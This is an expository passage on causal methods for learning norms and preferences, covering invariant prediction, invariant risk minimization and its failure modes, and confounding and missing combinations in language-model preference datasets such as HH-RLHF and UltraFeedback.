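Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical test. They call a source or condition of data collection an environment, and each board is one. For every possible set $S$ of features, the method checks whether

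$$P^e(Y \mid X_S) = P^{f}(Y \mid X_S) \quad \text{for all environments } e \text{ and } f$$

where $Y$ is approval and $X_S$ stands for the features in the set. It then names as causes only the features that belong to every set that passes:

$$\hat{S} = \bigcap_{S \text{ passes}} S$$

With two features there are four sets to test.

| Features in the set | Board 1 | Board 2 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
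| None | 50% approved | 50% approved | Yes |
| Consent | 75% if asked | 75% if asked | Yes |
| Tone | 90% if formal | 80% if formal | No |
| Both | 96% if asked and formal | 92% if asked and formal | No |

The method doesn't identify consent as a cause. It selects only features that appear in every set that passes, and the empty set also passes because readers approve half of the posts on both boards. The data rule out tone, but they contain no evidence that consent explains a difference between the boards, because the approval rates don't differ.

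This changes if borrowers on the second board ask for consent in 80% of posts. Readers there approve 65% of posts instead of 50%, so the empty set fails and consent is the only set left. A designer therefore has to vary the suspected cause as well as the suspected spurious features. Peters and colleagues prove, for linear models with Gaussian noise, that the method finds all the direct causes if each feature changes on its own in at least one environment. Changing a consequence of approval, such as tone, can only rule out that consequence as a cause.

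The method rarely returns a false cause. If each test wrongly rejects a true statement 5% of the time, the set of true causes passes with 95% probability, and whenever that set passes, the intersection contains only true causes. With small samples, the method returns no causes more often than it returns false ones. With 50 formal posts from each board, the gap between 90% and 80% is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so tone would often pass and the method would return nothing. With 500 posts from each, the gap is about 4.5 times its standard error. The number of sets also limits the method in practice, since 20 features give more than a million.

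### Why causes stay stable

Readers base their votes on whether the borrower asked, so they still judge each case in the same way if the volunteers change their rewriting habits or more people start asking. More generally, if a set of variables contains all the direct causes of approval, the relation between those causes and approval stays the same when anything else in the system changes. The relation between tone and approval can change, because it depends on how the volunteers rewrite the cases.

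The inference breaks down in several situations:

- People judge differently in different environments. If readers on the second board care less about consent, consent fails the test even though it affects approval on both boards.
- A direct cause is missing from the data. Say readers approve of borrowing with consent 90% of the time for cheap items and 60% for valuable ones. If half the items are valuable, the average is 75%, but on a board where 80% are valuable it is 66%. Consent alone then looks unstable.
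- A hidden factor affects both the conduct and the approval, as when close friends don't bother to ask and readers don't mind.
- The designer sorts the data by a consequence of approval. Splitting posts by how many angry replies they received puts most of the disapproved ones in one environment, which changes every relation with approval. Splitting them by the month in which people wrote them doesn't cause this problem.

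The opposite mistake is to use environments that hardly differ. Two random halves of one archive have the same distribution, so every set of features passes the invariance test. Tone would pass too if 90% of the approved posts and 10% of the others were formal on both boards, and the test couldn't exclude it however many posts the archives held. A designer should record where each item came from, because these methods can't compare sources that have been mixed together without labels.

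### Invariant risk minimization

Posts and photographs don't come with a list of features to test. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed a method, IRM, that learns the features as well. One function, $\Phi$, turns each item into features, and another, $w$, predicts from those features. With $R^e(\Phi, w)$ as the average error of this pair in environment $e$, and $v$ standing for any predictor that could replace $w$, the objective is

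$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \; \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi, w) \quad \text{where} \quad R^e(\Phi, w) = \min_{v} R^e(\Phi, v) \;\text{ for every } e$$

The condition requires that, given the features, the same predictor be best in every environment. If $\Phi$ keeps only the tone, the best predictor gives formal posts a 90% chance of approval on the first board and 80% on the second, so no single $w$ is best on both. If $\Phi$ keeps only consent, the best prediction is 75% on both boards.

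IRM selects the predictor with the smallest error among those that meet the condition. If tone were equally reliable on both boards, IRM would use it, whereas invariant causal prediction would not identify any cause.

IRM can also handle features that mix several variables. For example, a learner might have two scores for each post, consent plus tone and consent minus tone. Neither score has a stable relation to approval, but their average, which is consent, does. Causal representation learning aims to recover hidden variables like this from data, and having several environments is one way to make that possible.

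The exact objective is hard to compute, because checking the condition requires solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation called IRMv1. It fixes $w$ at 1, so that $\Phi$ makes the prediction itself, and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi, 1) + \lambda \, \Big\| \nabla_{w} R^e(\Phi, w) \big|_{w=1} \Big\|^2 \Big]$$

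The gradient shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in environment $e$. Suppose approval is scored as 1 and an objection as −1, and error is half the squared difference between the prediction and the score. The best compromise that uses only tone predicts 0.7 for formal posts and −0.7 for informal ones. Its gradient is −0.07 on the first board, where scaling the predictions up slightly would reduce the error, and 0.07 on the second, where scaling them down slightly would. Predictions of 0.5 and −0.5 based on consent have a gradient of zero on both boards.

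The tone predictor has a total error of 0.51 and the consent predictor 0.75. The squared gradients add up to 0.0098, so the consent predictor scores better only if $\lambda$ is above about 24. The two archives don't determine what $\lambda$ should be.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that the message boards are modelled on. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape predicted the label correctly 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

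| | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

These figures made IRM well known, but the comparison favored it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that the original researchers chose IRM's settings partly by how well it did in the test environment. Someone building a dataset to find out which features are spurious can't choose settings this way.

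### How many environments are enough

Two environments are enough to expose one spurious feature, but real posts differ in length, tone, spelling and much else. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a linear model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others vary between environments. It proves that exact IRM finds the best invariant predictor only if there are more environments than varying features. With 30 varying features of style, IRM would need at least 31 environments.

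With too few environments, the learner can combine features that vary between them into one that happens to look stable. Suppose readers' approval is correlated with formality and length, both measured on scales centred on zero, with the same amount of noise on every board. Approved posts average 2 for formality and 1 for length on one board, and 1 and 2 on another. The average of each feature differs between the boards, but their sum averages 3 on both. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) will use this sum, because it meets the invariance condition and helps to predict approval. A third board with averages of 2 and 2 would show that the sum isn't stable, since it averages 4 there.

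Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier proved a similar guarantee for linear models, which can also require up to one environment for each observed feature. They call this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. Kamath and colleagues show that almost any two environments are enough for exact IRM if the number of possible posts is finite and the environments vary smoothly in a certain mathematical sense. A learner can group a finite set of posts in only finitely many ways, whereas it can mix continuous scores in infinitely many proportions. So a designer who reduces each post to a short checklist may need far fewer environments, if the checklist includes what matters.

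The problem is worse for neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that relies on the stable features for nearly all posts resembling the training data, and on all features, including the spurious ones, for the rest. Its penalty is almost zero, but it fails in a new environment that is different enough, and it gets nearly everything wrong if the spurious relations are reversed there. The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Still, a small penalty is weak evidence that a network has learned the norm.

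### When the approximation makes things worse

IRMv1 can fail even with one spurious feature and unlimited data. Kamath and colleagues give an example that applies to the boards if consent correctly predicts approval 90% of the time on both, while tone does so 80% of the time on one and 75% on the other. The table shows what each method predicts for informal posts about borrowing with consent, and each method's error on a new board where tone correctly predicts approval only 10% of the time.

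| | Predicted chance of approval | Error on the new board |
|---|---|---|
| Exact IRM | 90% | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 72% | 0.28 |
| IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ | 65% | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on tone more than ordinary training does. Its penalty measures only whether scaling all the predictions together would improve them, so a predictor can satisfy it by being overconfident about some posts and underconfident about others.

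Adding more boards of the same kind doesn't fix this. If tone is right more than 72% of the time on every board, IRMv1 gives the same answer however many boards there are. It switches to consent alone once tone's average accuracy across the boards is between 29% and 71%. Adding one board where tone is right 10% of the time would bring the average down to 55%. A single environment where the suspect feature is usually wrong therefore helps more than many where it is only slightly less accurate.

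Kamath and colleagues also found that sampling error can do a lot of damage. When they changed the percentages in a three-environment example by at most half a point, the strict form of the penalty left only a predictor that gave the same answer for everything. A moderate $\lambda$ is more forgiving, which makes the choice of $\lambda$ even more important. (In experiments with neural networks on coloured digits, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training in the failing case, and not worse.)

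### The comparison with ordinary training

IRM has done no better than ordinary training on benchmarks of realistic images, which suggests that these failures are not rare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on seven collections of images, training 45,900 networks on some environments and testing them on a held-out one. Carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best earlier methods. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports an average accuracy of 70.9% for ordinary training and 70.6% for IRM across six of the collections.

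For most of these collections, the comparison doesn't directly test what IRM was designed to do. Moving from photographs to sketches changes what a dog looks like but not which features make it a dog, and there may be no feature whose relation to the label reverses between environments. Coloured MNIST does have such a feature, but ordinary training reached 51.5% accuracy on it and IRM 52.0%, averaged over the choice of test environment.

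A likely reason is how the settings are chosen. If a designer holds back some posts from the first two boards and picks whichever predictor does best on them, the designer will pick the one that uses tone, which scores 85% against 75%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings. For norms, this means collecting two additional environments, one for choosing the settings and one for the final test. In both, the spurious features should behave differently than in the training data.

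Arjovsky and colleagues suggest another reason why ordinary training does well. When annotators label what they see, the content causes the label, and the relation between the two is often already stable. Preference data have this stability if the designer stores exactly what the annotators read and the annotators judge by the same standards.

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, still defends IRM as a way to recover causal features if the environments are diverse enough, although Rosenfeld and colleagues' result shows that this condition can be hard to meet. Kamath and colleagues cite an argument by Ahuja and colleagues that IRM can outperform ordinary training only if the environments overlap substantially, so that similar items appear in several of them.

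Other methods now outperform IRM on the standard tests. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports scores of 81.1% for IRM, 83.8% for ordinary training and 86.4% for the best of the other methods compared, on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A designer would therefore do better to use IRM as one of several analyses than to plan a dataset around it.

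### Learning from demonstrators in several environments

Demonstrations can contain spurious features too. If people in one kitchen walk slowly when they carry plates, and the radio is usually on at those times, a learner that copies their actions may learn to walk slowly when the radio is on. Recording people in several kitchens where the radio is on at different times would break this correlation.

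*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) presents a method for learning from recorded demonstrations, without rewards or interaction with the environment. The method assumes that each observation mixes a state, which determines what the expert does, with noise that differs between environments. It learns one representation of the state for all environments and a separate representation of the noise for each, and keeps the state and noise representations statistically independent. It then learns to act from the state alone, with an added training term that keeps the learner close to situations the expert visited.

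Bica and colleagues tested this on control and healthcare tasks, where it generalised to unseen environments. They also tried adding the IRMv1 penalty to existing imitation methods, but this generally wasn't enough. One reason is that IRM treats each decision separately, even though each action affects which situations come next.

Their method's assumptions fit changes in surroundings better than changes in task. The experts must do the same task in every environment, each state must be equally common in every environment, and the environments may differ only in the noise. Someone who washes dishes handles fragile plates far more often than someone who makes toast, so these two tasks violate the second condition. Invariant causal prediction, however, benefits when a cause is more common in one environment than in another. Their method also requires the data to record everything that affects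 the expert's actions, which would exclude a cook who is quiet because somebody is asleep next door.

### Treating each expert as an environment

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, apply the idea to inverse reinforcement learning. Each expert counts as a separate environment, and what should stay the same is the relation between an action in a given state and whether it counts as expert behaviour. They add the IRMv1 penalty to the usual objective. In the simplest version, the penalty for expert $e$ is

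$$\Big\| \mathbb{E}_{e}[\varphi] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\varphi] \Big\|^2$$

where $\varphi$ stands for the learned features of a sequence of actions. The first term is their average in the expert's demonstrations, and the second is their average under the model.

Suppose three experts all reach a goal, but one always takes the left-hand route and the other two never do. A model can match all three experts exactly on reaching the goal, but not on the route. If it takes the left-hand route a third of the time, its gaps from the experts are 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, and the squares add up to 0.67. Training therefore favours features on which the experts agree.

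The first experiment used a grid with three groups of experts, who took different routes from one corner to the opposite one. The groups were very unequal in size, so one route dominated the pooled demonstrations. The reward learned from them overfitted the recorded paths and was of little use elsewhere. With the penalty, the reward rose towards the goal and reflected all the routes. The researchers judged this from maps of the reward.

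The second experiment used five simulated walking robots, with ten demonstrations for each. The researchers learned a reward from the demonstrations, changed the physics, for example the weight of the robot's body, and trained a new controller on that reward. For a four-legged robot whose weight had changed, the controller trained on a standard method's reward scored an average of 581, compared with 3,168 for the demonstrators. The invariance penalty improved the results of all three methods the researchers added it to. Across a range of weight changes, it helped one of these methods on three of the five robots and made no difference on the other two.

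However, the demonstrators in this experiment were already trained controllers with random noise added to 30% of their actions, and they didn't have different tastes. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty separately for each robot by looking at which values performed best. The results suggest that the penalty makes rewards more robust to noise, but they provide less evidence about whether it can separate a shared aim from personal preferences.

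Treating differences between experts as interventions also requires a strong assumption. Peters and colleagues allow interventions on anything except the target, which here is whether an action counts as good. If an expert wants something different, the target itself may have changed. Ovinnikov and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all the experts are close to optimal for one true goal, so that their preferences only affect how they pursue it. But a designer often wants to find out whether people share a standard.

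If eight cooks protect the plates and two don't, the averages differ between cooks, and the penalty counts against the norm just as it would against a preference for left-hand routes. Records of approval would avoid this problem if the two careless cooks still accept the norm.

### Stable across what?

Which relations pass an invariance test depends on what varies between the environments. If all the experts do the same task, the method keeps the aim of that task along with any norms, as happened with the table tennis demonstrations. This suits Ovinnikov and colleagues, who want to find the aim. The table shows which relations would stay stable in four designs for a study of kitchens. The first three designs cover one town, and the fourth adds other towns.

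| | Many people making toast | One person doing many tasks | Many people, each doing many tasks | The same in several towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown the bread on both sides | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hum while working | No | Yes, if this person hums | No | No |
| Don't break plates | Yes, if the task involves plates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Take your shoes off at the door | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if towns differ |

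Only the third design removes both task-specific aims and individual tastes while keeping the local norm about shoes. It has to be crossed, and even then it also keeps shared habits that aren't norms, such as walking round the wet patch.

### Norms that vary by place

The last column is a problem for anyone who wants to learn local norms. If readers approve of taking one's shoes off 90% of the time in one town and 50% in another, an invariance method discards shoes, just as it discards formal tone. The method does not distinguish a norm that changes between towns from an accident of how volunteers kept the archives, because both appear as a relation that varies.

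One remedy is to include the town among the features, so that the rule becomes "take your shoes off if you are in the first town". The test then works only if each town has several environments, such as three message boards with different volunteers. The norm about shoes should be the same on all the boards within a town, while the relation between tone and approval varies among them. If each town has only one board, every relation counts as stable, because the rule can include a separate result for each board, as in "formal posts get 90% approval on the first board and 80% on the second".

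By Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold, twelve environments with the same norms can rule out up to eleven varying features. If the twelve are spread evenly over three towns with different norms, the four in each town can rule out only three. A designer who expects norms to differ between towns may therefore need about as many environments in each town as the whole study would need if the towns shared the same norms.

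## Confounding and missing combinations in preference data for language models

An invariance test needs records sorted by source, but preference data for language models usually aren't sorted. A user types a question and clicks on the one of two answers they prefer, and the developer stores the question, the answers and the click. The record doesn't show why the user asked that question or which answer someone else would have chosen. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use a framework from the statistics of drug trials to work out when such records still reveal what people in general would choose.

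### A comparison as a treatment

In a drug trial, a patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and nobody can observe how the same patient would have done otherwise. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat a prompt $x$ with two responses $y$ and $y'$ as the treatment and the annotator's choice as the outcome. They write $L(x; y, y')$ for the choice a person would make on seeing that combination, with 1 for $y$ and 0 for $y'$. Everyone has such a choice for every combination, but the data contain only the choices about combinations people saw. Three assumptions are enough to fill the gap:

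- Consistency means that the recorded choice is the person's choice about exactly this prompt and these responses. It fails if the annotator saw a neat table and the dataset stores a jumble of symbols.
- Unconfoundedness means that no hidden factor affects both what people see and how they judge it. It fails if an app shows long answers only to subscribers, who also have more patience for reading.
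- Overlap means that every combination of prompt, responses and kind of annotator has some chance of appearing. It fails if a developer sends all medical questions to doctors, because the data then contain no patient's view of a medical answer.

If all three hold, then

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X = x,\, Y = y,\, Y' = y']$$

The left side is the share of all people who would choose $y$ if everyone saw this comparison. The right side is the share among those who did see it.

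Overlap can't hold literally for text, since most possible answers will never appear in any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of features, such as topic, tone and correctness, captures everything about a text that affects people's choices. They then need only latent overlap, which means that every combination of features has some chance of appearing. Latent overlap fails if work-related questions always get formal answers. Annotators then never see an informal answer to such a question, so researchers can't tell from the data whether annotators would mind one.

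The weak point is the set of features, which has to include everything that affects the choice. In practice, a neural network has to find these features itself, without labels. If two features nearly always occur together, the network may rely on the wrong one.

### Scores within a prompt and across prompts

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share $p$ of annotators who choose $y$ fixes the gap between the two scores:

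$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

As before, the choices leave the level of the scores open for each prompt, which matters for comparing tasks.

Suppose annotators compare truthful and made-up replies to each of two requests. For a job reference, 88% choose the truthful reply, and for a bedtime story, the choices split evenly. Scores of 3 for the truthful reference, 1 for the dishonest one and 7 for both stories fit these choices, but so would the same reference scores with −7 for both stories. We therefore can't conclude from the first set of scores that a dishonest reference is worse than an invented story.

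A designer can still compare the gaps. Making things up lowers the score by 2 points in a reference but not at all in a story, which suggests that the norm against it applies only to references. But this comparison assumes that annotators are equally careful in both tasks, since careless clicking also shrinks a gap.

Comparisons within prompts don't connect responses to different prompts. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that how efficiently a learner can use comparisons depends on how one-sided the choices are and how well the comparisons connect the items. A reward model will assign a score to every response to every prompt, but the differences in scores between prompts come from how the network extrapolates.

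In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) suggest comparing responses to different prompts, which the Bradley–Terry model allows. They argue that annotators would make fewer mistakes because the scores in such pairs tend to be further apart. In their example, where scores follow a bell curve, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. Their formula gives 72.5% for cross-prompt pairs if prompts differ from one another as much as responses to one prompt do.

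However, the annotators in their experiments were simulated. Real annotators would have to decide whether a good job reference is better than a good bedtime story, and their answers would partly reflect their opinion of the requests. Asking whether a single reply is acceptable, as the anchor questions in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* do, also sets a level for comparing replies to different requests, provided people apply the same threshold to references and stories.

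The prompt can also change the gaps between responses' scores, since a very short answer may suit a request for a summary but not a request for a bedtime story. If the prompt only raised or lowered all the scores together, a reward model would not need it to compare responses.

### When users write their own prompts

Confounding arises easily when the people who judge the answers also wrote the questions. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other people do. The table adds hypothetical numbers to this example, chosen so that the topic has no effect on anyone's preferences.

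| | Niche questions | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who choose the technical answer | 80% | 80% |
| Other users who choose the technical answer | 30% | 30% |
| Share of questions that come from experts | 90% | 10% |
| Recorded choices of the technical answer | 75% | 35% |

A reward model trained only on the last row will learn that niche questions call for technical answers. A patient with a rare disease will then get a technical answer, although 70% of such users would prefer the plain version. If the developer had assigned the questions at random to equal numbers of experts and others, they would have preferred the technical answer 55% of the time on both kinds of question.

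Recording who is an expert also solves the problem, but only if each group judges both niche and everyday questions, so that the developer can compare the two kinds within each group. If experts ask all the niche questions and none of the others, the developer has the same problem as with two annotators who rate different tasks.

If nobody recorded expertise, the data may still narrow down the answer. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) recommends partial identification, which means reporting the range of answers that fit the data. Suppose the developer knows only that experts cast 90% of the votes on niche questions and that the technical answer won 75% of all votes on those questions. Then between 72% and 83% of the experts' votes went to the technical answer. For the other users, the patients, any share from 0 to 100% is possible.

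Real users' prompts do depend on who they are, though less neatly. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected conversations from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who wrote their own prompts and rated the responses. The researchers estimated how age, gender, religion and other characteristics affected which of 22 topics people raised. About 11% of these effects were statistically significant, compared with the 1% or so expected by chance. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel.

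But people from different groups also asked similar things. In 84% of clusters of closely related prompts, the participants were at least as diverse as a random sample would be. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. People still differed in their preferences when the prompt was the same, so different topics can't explain all the disagreement. This suggests fairly good overlap, at least on popular subjects and for the characteristics the researchers recorded. It doesn't show overlap in what users were trying to achieve.

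### Truthful answers that also follow instructions

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested weak overlap between features on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and responses with scores for several qualities. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score.

Suppose the true reward gives truthfulness a weight of 0.25 and instruction-following a weight of 0.75. Response A scores 5 for truthfulness and 2 for instruction-following, while response B scores 3 and 4. B wins, with a reward of 3.75 to A's 2.75. A learner that swaps the weights gives A 4.25 and B 3.25, and wrongly picks A. If A were better in both respects, any positive weights would lead to the right choice, so a learner can infer how much each quality matters only from pairs in which the two conflict.

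The researchers built four training sets of 15,000 pairs, varying the correlation between the two qualities, and trained a reward model on the choices without showing it the scores. They tested it on new pairs with the same correlation and on reversed pairs, in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The share of conflicting pairs in the table comes from their formula for bell-curve scores, $\tfrac12 - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the correlation.

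| Correlation in training | Conflicting pairs | Accuracy on matched data | Accuracy on reversed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on matched data hardly changes, so a developer who tests only on data from the same source would not notice the problem. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, close to the value in the third row. The model loses about 5 points on reversed data even when the qualities are uncorrelated in training, because the two responses in a conflicting pair tend to be closer overall, since an advantage in one quality partly cancels a disadvantage in the other. Correlation in training roughly doubles that loss.

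*UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that the scores come from the language model GPT-4, so the natural correlation may partly reflect GPT-4's tendency to give high scores on everything to a response it rates well overall. The experiment shows how a reward model handles correlated features, but not how people weigh truthfulness against obedience.

### Questions tied to objectives

A second experiment uses HH-RLHF, a dataset that Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some annotators asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. Others tried to make it misbehave and chose the more harmful reply, which developers treat as the worse one. The kind of prompt therefore shows exactly what each annotator was judging, and nobody judged whether a reply to a hostile prompt was helpful.

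The conversations also developed differently, because each continued from the chosen reply. Helpful conversations tended to get better and hostile ones worse. Bai and colleagues believed this made it hard to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and recommended having annotators choose the better reply in both kinds of conversation.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, so that every pair has a label for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could then choose how often the prompt type matches the objective. At 100% they had the original dataset, and at 50% the prompt type contained no information about the objective. They trained three reward models on 30,000 examples each:

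- The base model is a small network that takes a numerical summary of the text, together with the objective, and outputs a score.
- The multihead model first turns the text into features without seeing the objective. Two separate output networks then use these features, one to score helpfulness and the other harmlessness.
- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the objective from the features. Training rewards the feature network for making this guess fail, so that it discards signs of the prompt type.

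The table shows how often each model agreed with the labels on mismatched cases, such as the helpfulness of a reply to a hostile prompt.

| Training examples in which prompt type and objective match | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

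With a perfect match in training, all three models score below 55%, where guessing would give 50%. On matched cases, the same models score 64.1%, 67.9% and 68.4%. For comparison, Bai and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time.

Separating the features from the objective improves the multihead model's score on mismatched cases by up to 3 points over the base model. Adversarial training adds most when the match is strong but imperfect. With a 90% match, the adversarially trained model does about as well as the multihead model does with an 80% match, so adversarial training helps roughly as much as doubling the number of mismatched examples. It doesn't help at 100%, because each output network has then been trained on only one type of prompt.

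Discarding signs of the prompt type to hide the annotator's objective could also remove information that is relevant to judging a response. For example, whether a request concerns explosives helps predict the objective, but it also affects how harmful a detailed answer would be.

### Slow learning and missing information

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that the UltraFeedback result is not a failure of identification. Even at a correlation of 0.9, about 14% of the pairs are conflicting, so unlimited data would reveal the right weights. The learner is slow because most pairs carry no information about the weights. A designer would need about 3.5 times as much data to get as many conflicting pairs as with uncorrelated qualities. At a correlation of 1 there are no conflicting pairs, so any positive weights fit every choice and more data does not help. HH-RLHF in its original form is probably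 such a case.

The accuracy figures, 57.8% and 54.9%, are too similar to distinguish confounding from missing combinations. To check for missing combinations, a designer can count the examples of each combination, or double the dataset and see whether accuracy on the rare ones improves. Confounding needs a separate check because it can persist even when every combination is common. Frauen and colleagues give the example of an automated judge that favours long responses. If no unbiased human labels exist, using this judge on more responses only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

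### Collecting the missing combinations

The most direct remedy for confounding is to assign prompts to annotators at random. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation across a representative population the gold standard. Random assignment breaks the link between annotators' characteristics and the prompts they see, even if nobody knows which characteristics matter. Annotators may still disagree, so the designer has to record who gave which answer to study their differences.

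Random assignment of prompts isn't enough if each annotator judges different responses under a different objective. Having people judge the same items under several objectives fills in the missing combinations. For a reply to a hostile prompt, this means asking which response is more helpful as well as which is less harmful. Judging every item under both objectives may be unnecessary. In the HH-RLHF experiment, raising the share of mismatched examples from zero to 10% gave the adversarial model just over half the improvement that raising it to 50% did. For the base model, the figure was only a fifth, so how many double judgments can be skipped depends on the method of analysis. The labels in this experiment were also synthetic.

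Shared items also help to compare annotators. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves this for a model in which choices depend only on the product of an expert's reliability and the reward gap between replies, so it relies on comparisons that both experts have labelled. Suppose expert A chooses the better reply 88% of the time on one set of items and expert B does so 98% of the time on another. B may be twice as reliable, or the reward gaps in B's items may be twice as large. If both experts also judge the same additional pair of replies, and A chooses the better one 73% of the time and B 88%, then B is twice as reliable and the reward gaps in the original two sets were about equal.

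Finally, the designer should record which objective each comparison was labelled for. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on all of HH-RLHF, which combines helpfulness and harmlessness labels, without indicating which objective applied. They then tested it on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into harmful behaviour. The reward model scored the harmful response higher than the safe one for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness labels alone. But the harmlessness model was only 49.5% accurate at judging helpfulness, about what guessing would achieve, so dropping one objective doesn't solve the problem.

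A designer who knows the objective can at least decide how to combine the two scores. If nobody recorded the objective, a model that estimates a range of scores for each response can reveal that this information is missing, though it can't recover the missing labels. In one version of this method, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two together.

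Ordinary users don't state their objectives, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking them for reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trains a reward model to score behaviour by features related to the stated reason, such as "avoids collisions", and to give other features less weight. When the correlations in the training data no longer held, the model was up to 1.5 times as accurate as other methods. The timing of the question seems to matter, because in the PRISM study, what people said they valued before the conversations correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. A general questionnaire at the start is therefore a poor substitute for asking about each choice.

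### Objections to randomised prompts

Randomised prompts are unrealistic because people ask language models their own questions. The confounding may even help a developer who only wants to please current users. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM-X* that the prompt partly reveals what kind of person is asking, so a model tuned on everyone's pooled choices can adapt to different users without knowing who they are.

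They invited 530 PRISM participants back to compare models without knowing which was which. Tuning a model to each person's earlier choices was only marginally better than tuning it to the pooled choices. This result fits their explanation, but we would also see it if most people wanted much the same thing. Either way, a model that infers people's preferences from the topic will make mistakes when different people start asking about that topic, as with the patient who has a rare disease.

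People may also be poor judges of responses to questions they would never ask. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) compared users' ratings of their own conversations with ratings from outside annotators. In about a third of cases, the user agreed with the minority of annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements from each of two datasets and found that many arose because the prompt was unclear and each response answered a different reasonable reading of it. The person who wrote the prompt would know which reading was intended, but a randomly chosen annotator has to guess.

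This evidence is a good reason to ask the writer of each prompt for a sentence about its purpose and to show that sentence to the other annotators. It is a weaker reason to avoid random assignment when the aim is to learn norms. The prompt's writer can best judge whether an answer was what they wanted, but other people have to say whether they would object to it, and evidence of their objections distinguishes a norm from a preference.

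Some judgments require knowledge, such as knowing enough chemistry to tell whether a recipe is dangerous, so designers should randomly assign each item only among people who can understand it. The conclusions then apply only to those people. A reasonable compromise is to let users judge their own prompts and also send a random share of those prompts to other people. This keeps the realistic data and adds some of the missing combinations.

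### Combining several datasets

Most developers already have preference data from several sources, and one source may contain combinations that another lacks. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their assumptions are sufficient for identification but not necessary, and that data from several environments may allow it under weaker assumptions. They leave that case to later work.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains reward models on one dataset and evaluates them on others, which have their own prompts, response styles and annotation rules. The same design could show whether a supposed norm holds beyond one group of annotators, though a model's failure on another dataset wouldn't show whether the different prompts, annotators or instructions were responsible.

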